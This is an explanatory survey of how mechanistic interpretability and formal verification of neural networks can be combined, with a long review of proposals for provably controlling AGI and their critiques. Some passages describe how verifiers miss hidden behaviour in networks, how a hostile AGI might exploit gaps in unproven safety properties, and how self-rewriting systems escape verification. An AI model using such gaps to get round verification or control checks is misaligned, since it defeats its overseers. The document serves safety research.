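# Combining Mechanistic Interpretability with Formal Verification of Neural Networks

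## What interpretability and formal verification each show about a network

Mechanistic interpretability and formal verification are two ways of finding out what a trained neural network does. Interpretability researchers examine the network's internals and try to explain the algorithm it runs in terms a person can follow. Verification researchers specify a property the network should have and try to prove that it holds for every input in some set, often without learning why. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed combining the two to build AI systems that people could provably control. A small body of work has since applied the combination to real networks, most of them tiny.

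### What a network computes

A neural network is a function built from simple steps. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) starts with a network that has one input x. One node computes 2x + 1, and the next outputs max(0, 2x + 1). Training sets the constants 2 and 1, called weights (strictly, the 1 is a bias), and they stay fixed afterwards. The values that flow between nodes, called activations, change with the input. The function max(0, z) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear step such as ReLU, the whole network would reduce to one straight-line function. Practical networks arrange their nodes, or neurons, in layers, and each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations. A classifier has one output per class and predicts the class with the largest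 output.

Language models use an architecture called the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the work of one transformer block as two additions, where H holds the vectors of all the tokens:

H′ = H + Attention(H)

H″ = H′ + MLP(H′)

Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, it scores the tokens it can attend to, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and adds a weighted mix of information from those tokens. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is an ordinary layered network that works on each token separately. Because both parts only add to H, a running total called the residual stream passes through the whole model. Researchers can therefore study one component's contribution by itself, but a small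 error in one component can also reach every later component.

### What interpretability produces

Interpretability research can identify a circuit, which is a subset of a network's components and their connections that is said to carry out a particular behaviour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) treats a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation graph. The researcher decides how fine the graph is, so a node might be a single neuron or a whole attention head (one of the units that do the scoring and mixing).

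Researchers usually test a circuit by ablation, also called patching. They replace all activations outside the circuit with zeros, averages, or activations recorded on other inputs, then check whether the output changes. If it hardly changes, the circuit counts as faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computes. Some critics consider zeros arbitrary because zero activations may never have occurred in training. Hadad and colleagues argue more broadly that, whichever replacement is used, the test covers only a finite sample, and a slight change to the input or the replacement values can make the circuit and the network disagree even if they agreed at every point tested.

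Interpretability also produces features. Single neurons in a language model tend to fire for several unrelated things, so researchers train a second, more readable network to imitate part of the first. The commonest of these replacement networks is the sparse autoencoder. It takes a vector h from the residual stream and tries to give the same vector back:

SAE(h) = W_dec · φ(W_enc · h + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ h

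Here the W's are weight matrices, the b's are biases, and φ is a ReLU or a similar function. The middle layer has many more entries than h, but training pushes nearly all of them to zero on any given input. Each entry is a feature, labeled (for example, "pathogens") from a summary of the inputs that activate it. A transcoder has the same form but a harder task. It reproduces an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it approximates a computation, while the autoencoder only reconstructs h.

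It is unclear how far the features can be trusted. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) points out that without a known right answer, nobody can tell whether a feature is genuine or an artifact of the reconstruction. Ladner and Althoff found that features also shift under paraphrase. In their opening example, a synonym swap changes the active features from ones describing the cultivation of a pathogen to ones describing workplace culture. When they changed a single word in sentences given to GPT-2, the overlap between the top 20 autoencoder features before and after fell to 0.27 in the worst layer, on a scale where 1 means no change. Some of that drop comes from GPT-2 itself, whose next-token prediction changed on 21% of these rewordings.

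### What verification produces

A verifier takes a network, a description of the allowed inputs, and a description of the forbidden outputs. It tries to establish that no allowed input leads to a forbidden output. Researchers have mostly studied one property, local robustness. Take an image x* and let every pixel change by at most ε. The network is locally robust at x* if every image within that range gets the same class as x*:

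for all x with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε, class(x) = class(x*)

In theory there are infinitely many such images, so testing the network on every one is impossible. The property is also modest, because, as Albarghouthi explains, nobody can define mathematically what a picture of a cat is, so nobody can prove that a network recognises cats. But one can state precisely that altering a few pixels should not change the network's label from "cat" to "cupboard".

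A verifier can return "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "true", and complete if the verifier returns "true" whenever the property holds. A program that tries a million inputs and returns "true" when none of them fails is complete, because it will find no counterexample where none exists. It is not sound, because a counterexample may lie among the inputs it did not try. An ablation test on sampled inputs is also complete but not sound. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, because it never wrongly returns "true", but it is useless.

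For ReLU networks, a verifier can in principle be both sound and complete, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The difficulty comes from the ReLUs, each of which is either on or off. A network with 300 of them, like each network in a well-known aircraft collision-avoidance set, has up to 2^300 on/off patterns. Leading verifiers start with bounds that are quick to compute, split the problem into cases if those bounds are too loose, and stop when time runs out.

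*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual competition that shows the current state of the art. One of the test networks, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, though some of the questions about it concern changes to a single pixel. The image transformers are far smaller. Their designers cut them to two or three layers and replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, to make verification feasible. The competition also included six image classifiers trained specifically to be easy to certify. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness questions about these six, and it left 2,994 undecided. On the network where it did worst, it timed out on 14% of the questions.

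Verifiers that are sound in theory can also give wrong answers in practice. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer on the main track that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The number of such answers ranged from one for α,β-CROWN to 955 for Agate, an early work in progress. Szász and colleagues raise the deeper problem that proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, while computers round. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 evaluates to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The researchers built networks with hidden behaviour that such differences trigger, and every verifier they tested missed it. A certificate therefore applies to the mathematical network, and to the deployed one only if someone has also accounted for its floating-point arithmetic.

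### Two copied neurons

Interval bound propagation is the simplest sound method, and it shows where an interpretation can help. In one pass that takes little compute, the verifier pushes a range of infinitely many inputs through the network, keeping only a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value. To add two ranges, it adds their lower ends and their upper ends. Multiplying a range by a negative number swaps its ends. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the verifier can apply it to each end directly. In one of Albarghouthi's examples, a neuron computes 2x₁ + x₂ with x₁ in [0, 1] and x₂ in [2, 3]. The result lies in [2, 5], which a ReLU leaves unchanged.

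If a network takes an input x in [0, 1] and computes y = a − b from two identical neurons, a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x), its output is always 0. Interval propagation bounds a and b separately to [0, 1], so it bounds y to [−1, 1]. This bound is correct but too wide, because it allows a = 1 with b = 0, which can never occur. A verifier using this bound to show y < 0.5 must return "unknown". If the next layer multiplies y by 100, the range grows to [−100, 100]. Researchers call this the dependency problem, and *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) addresses it by carrying formulas in the inputs through the network instead of numbers.

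Someone who has studied the weights and noticed that the two neurons are copies can do better. Two comparisons confirm that the neurons have the same incoming weight and the same bias, so their outputs are equal for every input. They can then substitute a for b in the proof, which gives y = a − a = 0 exactly.

More precise verifiers can sometimes find this unaided. Albarghouthi describes one family, based on shapes called zonotopes, that writes every quantity as a formula in shared unknowns, each ranging over [−1, 1]. For x in [0, 1], both ReLUs pass x along unchanged, so the two formulas match and cancel. For x in [−1, 1], each ReLU may be on or off, so the method has to approximate. Albarghouthi's rule turns ReLU(x) into 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂, where e₁ is x and e₂ covers the approximation error. The second neuron gets its own error term, giving 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₃. Subtracting leaves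 0.25e₂ − 0.25e₃, which can be anything in [−0.5, 0.5]. This range is half as wide as the plain interval answer, and using the fact that the neurons are copies narrows it to 0.

Most trained networks are unlikely to contain exact copies of a neuron, so near-copies are the more useful case. *ReluDiff* (2020), which compares pairs of similar networks, gives the example of ReLU(2.1x) and ReLU(2x) for x in [−1, 1]. Bounding each output separately puts the difference in [0, 2.1] − [0, 2] = [−2, 2.1]. A proof can instead start from the approximate interpretation that the two neurons are the same, and bound its error. A ReLU never widens the gap between two numbers, so |ReLU(u) − ReLU(v)| ≤ |u − v|. Here |2.1x − 2x| is at most 0.1, so the difference must lie in [−0.1, 0.1].

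### What each method establishes

| | Interpretability alone | Verification alone | What the pair could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | The ones sampled for the test | Every input in a stated set, often a small region around one example | Larger sets, because known structure cuts the number of cases |
| Strength of evidence | Empirical: one untested input can overturn it | Proof when the verifier decides, nothing when it returns "unknown" | Proofs where a verifier alone gives up, and a certified limit on the interpretation's error |
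| What a person learns | A candidate account of the algorithm | Whether the property holds, sometimes with a counterexample | Which parts of the account carry the guarantee |
| What it leaves open | Behaviour on other inputs, and whether features are genuine | Why the property holds, and everything outside the specification | Whether the specification was the right one, and how to bound the parts nobody understands |

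The last column lists results that are possible but hard to achieve. ARC, the Alignment Research Center, which funded early work on such proofs, illustrates the difficulty with a circuit from an image network in which one curve-detecting neuron feeds a later one. An interpretability researcher can read the weights between the two and call the later neuron explained. A proof must also rule out some other neuron cancelling the first one's signal, and in general must allow for every interaction in the network, including those unrelated to the behaviour. Ordinary ablation fills the unexplained parts with zeros or averages, but a proof must fill them with the values that hurt the claim most, which amounts to a worst-case ablation.

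### Why the interpretation need not be trusted

Suppose the person reading the weights mistakenly labels two neurons as near-copies, when the first is ReLU(2.1x) and the second is ReLU(−2x). The inequality still applies and gives |2.1x + 2x| ≤ 4.1, so the proof puts the difference in [−4.1, 4.1]. The true range is [−2, 2.1], which plain interval arithmetic would have given exactly. The bound is still valid, but the mistaken interpretation made it twice as wide as necessary.

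The same protection extends to larger proofs that have the right form. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) splits each proof into a program that computes a bound from the weights and a mathematical argument that this bound is valid whatever the weights are. The interpretation guides the choice of program but plays no part in the argument. In the copied-neuron case, the program is the subtraction of two weights and the argument is the inequality about gaps. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), an essay on what makes a good interpretation, describes this as a verifier that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound, which tightens as the explanation gets more precise. Gross and colleagues found suggestive evidence of this in small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. Their interpretation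 simplifies one matrix in the network, and in models where the simplification was more accurate, proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds.

Users of a proof must still trust the general argument, the code that computes the bound, its handling of rounding, and the specification, since a proof can be correct but establish the wrong property. The interpretation can come from an untrusted source, such as a hunch, a training run or the output of another AI system. In the podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross told the host, Filan, that this is a reason to want proofs. OpenAI once had a language model label the neurons of another, and it is hard to know how far to believe the labels. If the model had to produce a proof, its understanding could be graded by how short the proof is and how tight a bound it gives.

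## Tegmark and Omohundro's case for provable control

A correct proof is correct even if an untrusted AI system wrote it. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) used this fact in a plan for controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that thinks at least as well as people across most tasks. Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro is an AI researcher who heads Beneficial AI Research. Under their plan, powerful AI systems would have to prove that their code or actions obey rules set by people. Computers, drones and laboratory machines would not run code or carry out actions without a valid proof. The paper's subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI".

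### Hard to find, cheap to check

A formal proof is a string of symbols in which each line follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Finding one is a search problem. If each symbol can take two values, there are 2^n candidate strings of length n, so each added symbol doubles the number of candidates. Checking a proof is much faster. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that has only 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. Someone who receives a million-line proof from an AI system can therefore rely on it without trusting the system, as long as they trust the axioms, the statement at the end and the checker, which is short enough for a person to read.

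The search gets much easier if the prover can split it. Suppose a halfway statement divides a proof of length 2n into two proofs of length n. The prover then searches 2^n + 2^n strings instead of 2^2n, which for n = 50 means about 2 × 10^15 instead of 10^30. To get this saving, the prover needs a good halfway statement. Programmers usually have an informal argument for why each part of their code works, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI provers to use these arguments as a guide. Nobody has such an argument in advance for a trained network, so interpretability would have to supply one.

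When Tegmark and Omohundro wrote their paper, the best system could prove 82.6% of a set of Metamath theorems without help. In 2025, Omohundro's *Regulating AGI* cited a prover that solved 92.2% of miniF2F, a benchmark of mostly competition-level problems, and provers have since well surpassed that level. The paper's forecast about automated theorem proving has proved more accurate than its other forecasts.

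### From proofs to control

In a 1998 thesis, George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. Necula first applied the idea to modest properties such as type safety, which rules out mistakes like treating a number as a memory address. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend it to any safety rule that someone can state formally. The receiving computer checks the proof against the specification and does not run the program if the check fails.

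The check achieves little if an attacker can switch it off, so the plan adds "provably compliant hardware", chips that cannot run code without a valid proof. Sensors would detect tampering and erase the chip's cryptographic keys. "Provable contracts" apply the same check to physical actions. A DNA synthesiser or a drone would act only after secure hardware had confirmed that the action satisfies a formal rule. Because the rules will need changing, "meta-contracts" govern how people may change them, for example by a specified voting procedure.

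The paper describes a case in which terrorists use an AGI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it, and release it from drones. Data centres would not run the uncertified design program, the synthesis machine would not make the sequence, and the drones would not fly. The attackers would have to get past all of these checks.

The plan uses proofs in two ways, and only the first needs interpretability. The first is to prove something about an AI system's own code, which requires somebody to understand the code well enough to do so. The second is to have the system attach a proof to each action it proposes, in which case the system can remain a black box because the checker examines only the action and not how the system arrived at it. In both cases people decide on the specification, and AI may write the code and the proof but not the checker.

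### Interpretability as a way of extracting programs

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the making of proof-carrying code into four steps:

1. Discover the algorithms and knowledge that the task requires. Machine learning already did this better than people for tasks such as translation.
2. Write the specification. People keep this step in their own hands, with AI helping them to find properties they have missed.
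3. Write code that meets the specification.
4. Prove that the code meets it.

Writing the code and proving it correct were the bottleneck in 2023. Human experts had done both for seL4, the small core of an operating system, but only with what the paper calls "gargantuan effort".

Tegmark and Omohundro want interpretability to diagnose trustworthiness, improve it and guarantee it. A tool that finds a deceptive circuit would help with diagnosis, and one that helps engineers remove the circuit would help with improvement. For a guarantee, they require tools that convert what a network has learned into code that a verifier can handle. They expect that the systems people finally deploy will generally not be neural networks, because the insides of language models look "far too messy" to verify easily. Developers would therefore use interpretability to extract an algorithm, which they could then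 use without the network. Gross and colleagues' compact proofs, by contrast, certify the network itself.

A mistaken interpretation loosens the bound if the proof is about the network, as it did with the two mislabelled neurons. If the proof is about an extracted program, the mistake produces a program that does its job badly or fails its proof. An unsafe program can pass the checker only if the specification left out the property that mattered.

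Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect extraction to reduce performance. They argue that neural networks learn well because training can adjust the weights in small steps that reduce the error. Once training ends, the network is one of many ways to organise a large parallel computation, and ordinary software can be as efficient. This is true, but a program that carries out the network's multiplications one by one would match the network perfectly and be exactly as hard to verify. The plan needs a program that is much shorter than the weights, or that divides into parts a prover can handle separately, and the efficiency of ordinary software does not show that such a program exists for a language model.

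In *Provably Safe AI*, a December 2023 talk, Tegmark suggested that most of a large model's parameters store facts, so developers could move the facts into a database and verify the much smaller part that holds the algorithms. Tegmark's demonstration was a network that adds binary numbers, which software had converted into verified code. The demonstration doesn't show whether facts and algorithms can be separated cleanly in a model that has learned both together.

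Extraction also conflicts with the plan's rule that hardware may run only proven code. Peter McCluskey called the strategy plausible in his review *provably safe ai* (2023), on the blog Bayesian Investor, but pointed out that developers must run a network to train it. At that stage, nobody has proved anything about the network. The developers would need an exemption for training and a proof that nothing dangerous could leave the training run.

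### The argument from Gödel's completeness theorem

Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that provable safety is the only path to controllable AGI starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which is distinct from his better-known incompleteness theorems. Under the completeness theorem, any first-order sentence that holds in every structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro add that even the largest computer has finitely many states. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a capable and hostile AGI may find.

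For a finite machine, one can reach the same conclusion without the theorem. Let f be the rule that takes the machine from one state to the next, I the set of starting states and B the set of forbidden ones. The machine is safe exactly when some set of states S meets three conditions:

I ⊆ S,  f(S) ⊆ S,  S ∩ B = ∅

In words, the machine starts inside S, no step takes it out of S, and S contains no forbidden state. If outsiders can feed the machine inputs, the condition on f must hold for every input. If the machine is safe, the set of all states it can reach meets these conditions. So a safe finite machine always has a proof, which consists of listing that set and checking every entry.

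A list of the states in S can be too long to write down. A machine with one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 states, or about 10^2466, so a usable proof needs a short description of S instead. Take a 64-bit counter that starts at 0, adds 2 at every step, goes back to 0 when it overflows, and must never equal 7. It can reach 2^63 states, but the description "the counter is always even" replaces the whole list, because 0 is even, adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, and 7 is odd. Interpreting a network could provide descriptions like this one for a proof about it.

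Some safe machines may have no short proof of safety. Deciding whether a compactly described machine can reach a forbidden state is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. If every safe machine had a short proof that was quick to check, PSPACE would equal NP, a class that appears to be smaller, and nobody has proved that the two are equal.

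A missing proof can therefore mean that the machine is unsafe, that its proof is too long, or that nobody has searched well enough. McCluskey added that the specification may be stricter than safety requires. An attack can also exist but be too hard to find, and the theorem gives no reason to think an attacker will find it before a prover finds a proof. Engineers can still follow the practical advice to choose designs that have short proofs and refuse to run the rest, though this means rejecting some safe machines.

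Tegmark and Omohundro concede that infrastructure could be safe without anyone writing out the proof, but they object that people would then have to rely on evidence, which an adversary can fake. But the axioms that describe a chip also rest on evidence. In many memory chips, certain patterns of access flip bits that the program never wrote to, and attackers exploit this effect, known as Row Hammer. If the axioms state that memory changes only when a program writes to it, a prover can validly prove that those bits are safe even though an attacker can still flip them. Omohundro mentions this attack and proposes that AI generate code that provably avoids the dangerous patterns. That works once somebody has discovered the effect and added it to the axioms. The 2023 paper itself lists the gap between devices and their formal models as an open problem.

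### Proofs about biology and society

The gap is wider for the dangers the plan is mainly meant to prevent. In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that biology and the social world have no complete set of formal rules from which a proof could start. Even with such rules, a proof would require more detailed data about initial conditions, such as the state of a particular human body, than anyone can measure. Dickson's examples included the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had verified the onboard software. Their guarantee did not cover the landing, or even a defective transistor in the computer running the software.

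Omohundro replied that engineers can design systems whose safety is provable instead of having to verify existing ones. A proof also does not have to simulate the future. For example, a mass m on a spring of stiffness k follows m·x″ = −k·x, and its total energy, E = ½mv² + ½kx², is constant. Since ½kx² can be at most E, the displacement |x| can never exceed √(2E/k), however long the mass keeps moving. An upper limit on the energy is enough for this proof, so nobody has to measure the exact starting position. This is a fair answer to the demand for complete data, but it works because a spring has a conserved quantity, and nobody has found a comparable one for an epidemic or an election.

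Omohundro replied that the DNA synthesis machine would check each sequence against a whitelist approved by a biosafety board. Comparing a sequence with a list requires no biology, so the proof has to cover only the machine. This is much more feasible than Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 vision of AI that would synthesise only designs "provably safe for humans". It is also a weaker guarantee, because the board decides which sequences are safe without proving it.

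Tegmark and Omohundro both co-authored *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which made the role of the world model explicit. The paper describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model gives a mathematical account of how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

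In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objected that this only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing Python programs, and does not oppose formal methods in general. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book warning against building superintelligence, makes the same point. It does not call for a proof of safety, because a proof guarantees nothing about the real world if its assumptions about that world are wrong.

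Nora Ammann, who co-authored the framework, answered in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whenever the true temperature is below 50. Interval bounds on a neuron work the same way. Ammann applies the idea to viruses. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one would show that no pairing of a protein it encodes with a protein on the surface of human cells lets the virus in. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but it would not require simulating a whole body.

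This narrower task is still hard, because the model would need a guaranteed upper limit on how strongly any two proteins can interact, and even an accurate ordinary prediction does not provide one. Ammann acknowledges that the scheme is beyond current capabilities. A sequence can also do harm without entering a human cell, for instance by encoding a toxin or a crop disease, so the specification would cover only part of what people mean by "safe".

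Ammann also accepts limits that the 2023 paper did not set. A guarantee may be a proved bound on a probability, such as at most a 1% chance that a component overheats. Power grids and supply chains are promising applications, but chatbots are not, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety in it.

### Whether verified systems could compete

Hatfield-Dodds separately argued that verified software is welcome where it performs well, but that explicit programs are unlikely to beat machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Someone will keep using networks for those tasks, so the risks from networks will remain. Hatfield-Dodds also argued that restricting AI to passive tools would not help for long, because anyone can turn a tool into an agent with a simple loop that queries it for the best action, carries out the answer automatically and repeats.

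Omohundro agreed that proofs about the weights of a transformer are unlikely to be practical, and therefore emphasized "gatekeepers" that stand between a network and the world. The network may run any computation, but an action takes effect only if its proof passes. This preserves the network's abilities, which partly answers the objection about performance. However, the network must produce a proof for every action, and a gatekeeper cannot check work that has no formal specification, such as giving advice in conversation. Interpretability also has a smaller role than it had in 2023, because a gatekeeper can check a proof without any account of how the network works.

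The 2023 paper relies on law to stop people from skipping the proofs. The law would require all sufficiently powerful hardware worldwide to reject unproven code. If governments enforced this, verified systems would not need to outperform unverified ones, because unverified ones could not run on that hardware. Without enforcement, Hatfield-Dodds's objection still applies.

### The undecidability objection

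Critics also argue on mathematical grounds that no one can verify an AGI, even in principle. They usually start from Rice's theorem, which is about properties of what programs compute, such as never producing a harmful output. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

Tegmark and Omohundro's checker receives one program with one proof and accepts or rejects the proof. A program without a valid proof does not run, even if it is safe. The checker must therefore be sound but need not be complete, meaning that it does not have to recognize every safe program. Rice's theorem rules out only a procedure that is sound, complete and always gives an answer.

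Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, show that this policy limits what a system can do. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". They call it trusted if people assume that it is safe, and an AGI if it can solve every problem that a human can provably solve. They prove that no system can be all three. In the simplest version, a system A always finishes and judges whether programs halt. A program G runs A on G itself, then loops forever if A answers "halts" and stops at once otherwise. If A is safe, it cannot answer "halts", because that answer would be false, so G stops. Anyone who trusts A can therefore prove that G halts, but A cannot give that answer, so A is not an AGI.

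The theorem is correct, but it does not undermine a gatekeeper, which is supposed to withhold approval when in doubt. G is a harmless program that A must fail to approve. A stronger checker could approve it by adding "A is safe" to its axioms, but someone could then write a new G for that checker. Programs built to contradict their checker are not typical software, and the theorem does not settle the practical question of how much useful software a checker would fail to approve.

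In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) goes further and argues that general intelligence and certified safety fundamentally conflict. One proposal Gumbau Mezquita criticizes, made by Melo and colleagues in 2025, is to build AI only from finite machines that are guaranteed to halt. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can determine whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though the worst cases are PSPACE-hard. But a guarantee that covers every possible finite system at once is limited by Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can even list all the statements that hold in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita considers this wider guarantee necessary because an AGI may rewrite itself, and proves that no algorithm can tell in general whether a safe system will remain safe after its next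 rewrite.

A gatekeeper can treat each rewrite as a new program that needs a new proof before it runs. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this option but notes that the system has to stop and wait for a proof after every change, and that it cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too long.

Another of Gumbau Mezquita's theorems does not rule this out, although it appears to. It states that for every practical verification scheme, there is an evolving system that is unsafe throughout but that the scheme approves at every stage. Its definition of a scheme covers only verifiers that observe a system's behaviour on finitely many inputs, which is testing. The theorem is therefore a good argument against relying on tests, but it does not cover proof checkers. A proof checker reads the program and its proof, much as interval propagation works from a network's weights, so it is not limited to the inputs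 that someone has tried.

### What the authors have said since

In the December 2023 talk, Tegmark said that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as companies may not sell a drug without knowing how often it causes side effects. This policy is less demanding than the paper's proposal, because a bound on the probability of harm can be useful even if it is above zero. In July 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* discussed the future of the approach and placed it within the wider family of Guaranteed Safe AI.

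Omohundro develops the gatekeeper idea in a 2025 essay on liability law, which he expects to fail once AGI systems can hide where they came from, since victims would not know whom to sue. Provable contracts would prevent the harm instead of assigning blame for it afterwards. Each participant, human or machine, proposes an action along with a proof that the contract allows it, and the contract carries out the action only if the proof is valid. Cryptographic methods can compress a long proof into a short certificate and hide the private information that went into it. An untrusted system in another country could then return an answer with evidence that the answer is right.

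This applies to constraints that someone can state precisely. Omohundro expects AI to help by translating textbooks and safety manuals into formal language, at roughly four to ten times the original length. A checker can confirm that an action satisfies the translated rule, but not that the translation preserves the manual's intended meaning.

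## Writing down the claim to be proved

A theorem about a neural network must specify the object it is about, the inputs it covers and the property the output must have. These choices determine whether a proof is feasible and whether the result is useful. Researchers have worked mostly on the proofs. Albarghouthi calls coming up with the properties one of the hardest problems in verification, and the least discussed.

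### Choosing the object

The safest choice is to state the claim about the network that people will run, because a proof then applies to it directly. A circuit has fewer parts to account for, but a proof about it applies to the network only if a second theorem bounds the difference between the two.

Suppose one theorem states that, for every input in a set X, a circuit scores the correct class at least m higher than any other class. A second theorem states that each of the circuit's scores is within δ of the network's on X. At worst, the network scores the correct class δ lower than the circuit does and another class δ higher, so its margin is at least m − 2δ. If m > 2δ, the network classifies every input in X correctly. Both theorems must cover the same X, and δ must be a proved bound, not an average gap measured on samples. Hadad and colleagues certify bounds of this kind for circuits in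 image networks.

A replacement network also needs a bound on its distance from the original. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) builds a replacement network by running a language model up to a chosen layer, swapping the activation vector there for a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and running the remaining layers on the result. This replacement still contains most of the original model, so readable features at one layer do not by themselves make a proof shorter.

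Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, developers deploy the extracted program in place of the network, so they do not need to bound the difference between the two. If they keep running the network, a proof about the program does not apply to what users get until someone bounds that difference.

### Local and global claims

Most verifiers work with what is usually a local claim. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) writes it with an input condition φ and an output condition ψ for a network N:

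for all x: if x satisfies φ, then N(x) satisfies ψ

The claim is that no allowed input yields an unsafe output. For local robustness, φ describes a small region around one example, but for other properties it can cover every possible input. A fairness rule might require that two loan applicants who differ only in sex always get the same decision. This claim compares two runs, so φ describes a pair of inputs and the verifier has to analyse two copies of the network.

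A global claim is about an average. Gross and colleagues draw an input t and its correct answer l from a distribution D, score the model's output M(t) with a function f, and prove a lower bound b:

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b

If f is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is the model's accuracy.

Their transformers, which pick the largest of four numbers, show why average accuracy can be a better target for a proof than correctness on every input. The numbers run from 0 to 63, so there are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible sequences. The models are right 99.92% of the time on average, and a model with that accuracy gets about 13,000 sequences wrong. Such a model can't be proved correct on every sequence, but it may be possible to prove that its accuracy is at least 95%.

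Averages are a poor choice when one failure would be a disaster or an adversary picks the input. A bound of 99.9% still allows almost 17,000 failures in this example, and an attacker needs only one. To rule out any failure, the bound would have to exceed 1 − 1/16,777,216. Bounding the probability of a rare harmful output has the same difficulty. It is a global claim with b = 1 − p for some tiny p, where f is 0 for a harmful output and 1 otherwise. Some researchers therefore estimate such probabilities instead of proving bounds on them.

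The same proof strategy can sometimes work for both forms of claim. Gross told Filan that the proofs split the inputs into cases, bound the worst score in each case, and combine these bounds according to how likely each case is. Changing the probabilities assigned to the cases gives a bound for a different distribution. Requiring a perfect worst score in every case gives a claim about all inputs. The strategy stays valid, though the new bound may be much weaker.

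### Counting the inputs

A brute-force proof runs the model on every input. For the four-number transformer this takes about a minute. Each extra number multiplies the work by 64, so five numbers take about an hour and six take nearly three days. The table uses the same speed, 16.8 million inputs a minute, for other input sets. A large language model would take much longer per input.

| Inputs | How many | Time |
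|---|---|---|
| Four numbers from 0 to 63 | 64^4 ≈ 1.7 × 10^7 | 1 minute |
| A 20-word sentence with 5 choices for each word | 5^20 ≈ 9.5 × 10^13 | 11 years |
| Eight numbers from 0 to 63 | 64^8 ≈ 2.8 × 10^14 | 32 years |
| Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 10^50 | 10^37 years |

Real documents are longer than 20 words. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) counts the variants of film reviews that can be made by swapping words for permitted substitutes. The median review has 10^31 variants, and one has 10^271. The paper therefore proves its claim for a larger set of results that is easy to bound, so it fails to certify some reviews that are safe.

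The meaning of a network's inputs matters as well as the number of possible inputs, which is infinite even for one neuron with a real-valued input. *CAMUS* (2019) explains why researchers could prove safety rules for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. These networks have few input variables, and each one, unlike a pixel, has an explicit meaning, such as the position of an intruding aircraft. A safety rule can therefore be written as a set of inequalities between inputs and outputs.

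### True claims that are useless

A lower bound of 0% on accuracy is vacuous and needs no proof, but higher bounds can be almost as uninformative. A program that always answers 63 is right on 1 − (63/64)^4, or 6.1%, of the four-number sequences, so a bound of 5% does not even show that the transformer reads its input. Running a perfect model on half the inputs proves an accuracy of at least 50%, so an interpretation has to prove a higher bound with the same amount of computation. Vacuous local claims can be harder to notice. If a mistake in the input condition means that no input satisfies it, the claim is automatically true, and a verifier will correctly certify it. Finding one input that satisfies the condition guards against this.

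A region can also be too small to contain many realistic inputs. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, measured this for a system that recognises medical questions. A language model turns each sentence into a vector, and a small classifier with 30 inputs, the only part they verified, decides whether the sentence is medical. They drew a tiny cube around each of 989 medical questions, and the verifier proved that 97.86% of the cubes contained only points classified as medical. Then they generated 11,209 rewordings of the questions, using typing errors, changes of word order and paraphrases. Only ten fell inside a cube. Cubes ten times as wide, which in 30 dimensions have 10^30 times the volume, contained 28.49% of the rewordings, but the verifier succeeded on only 5% of those cubes.

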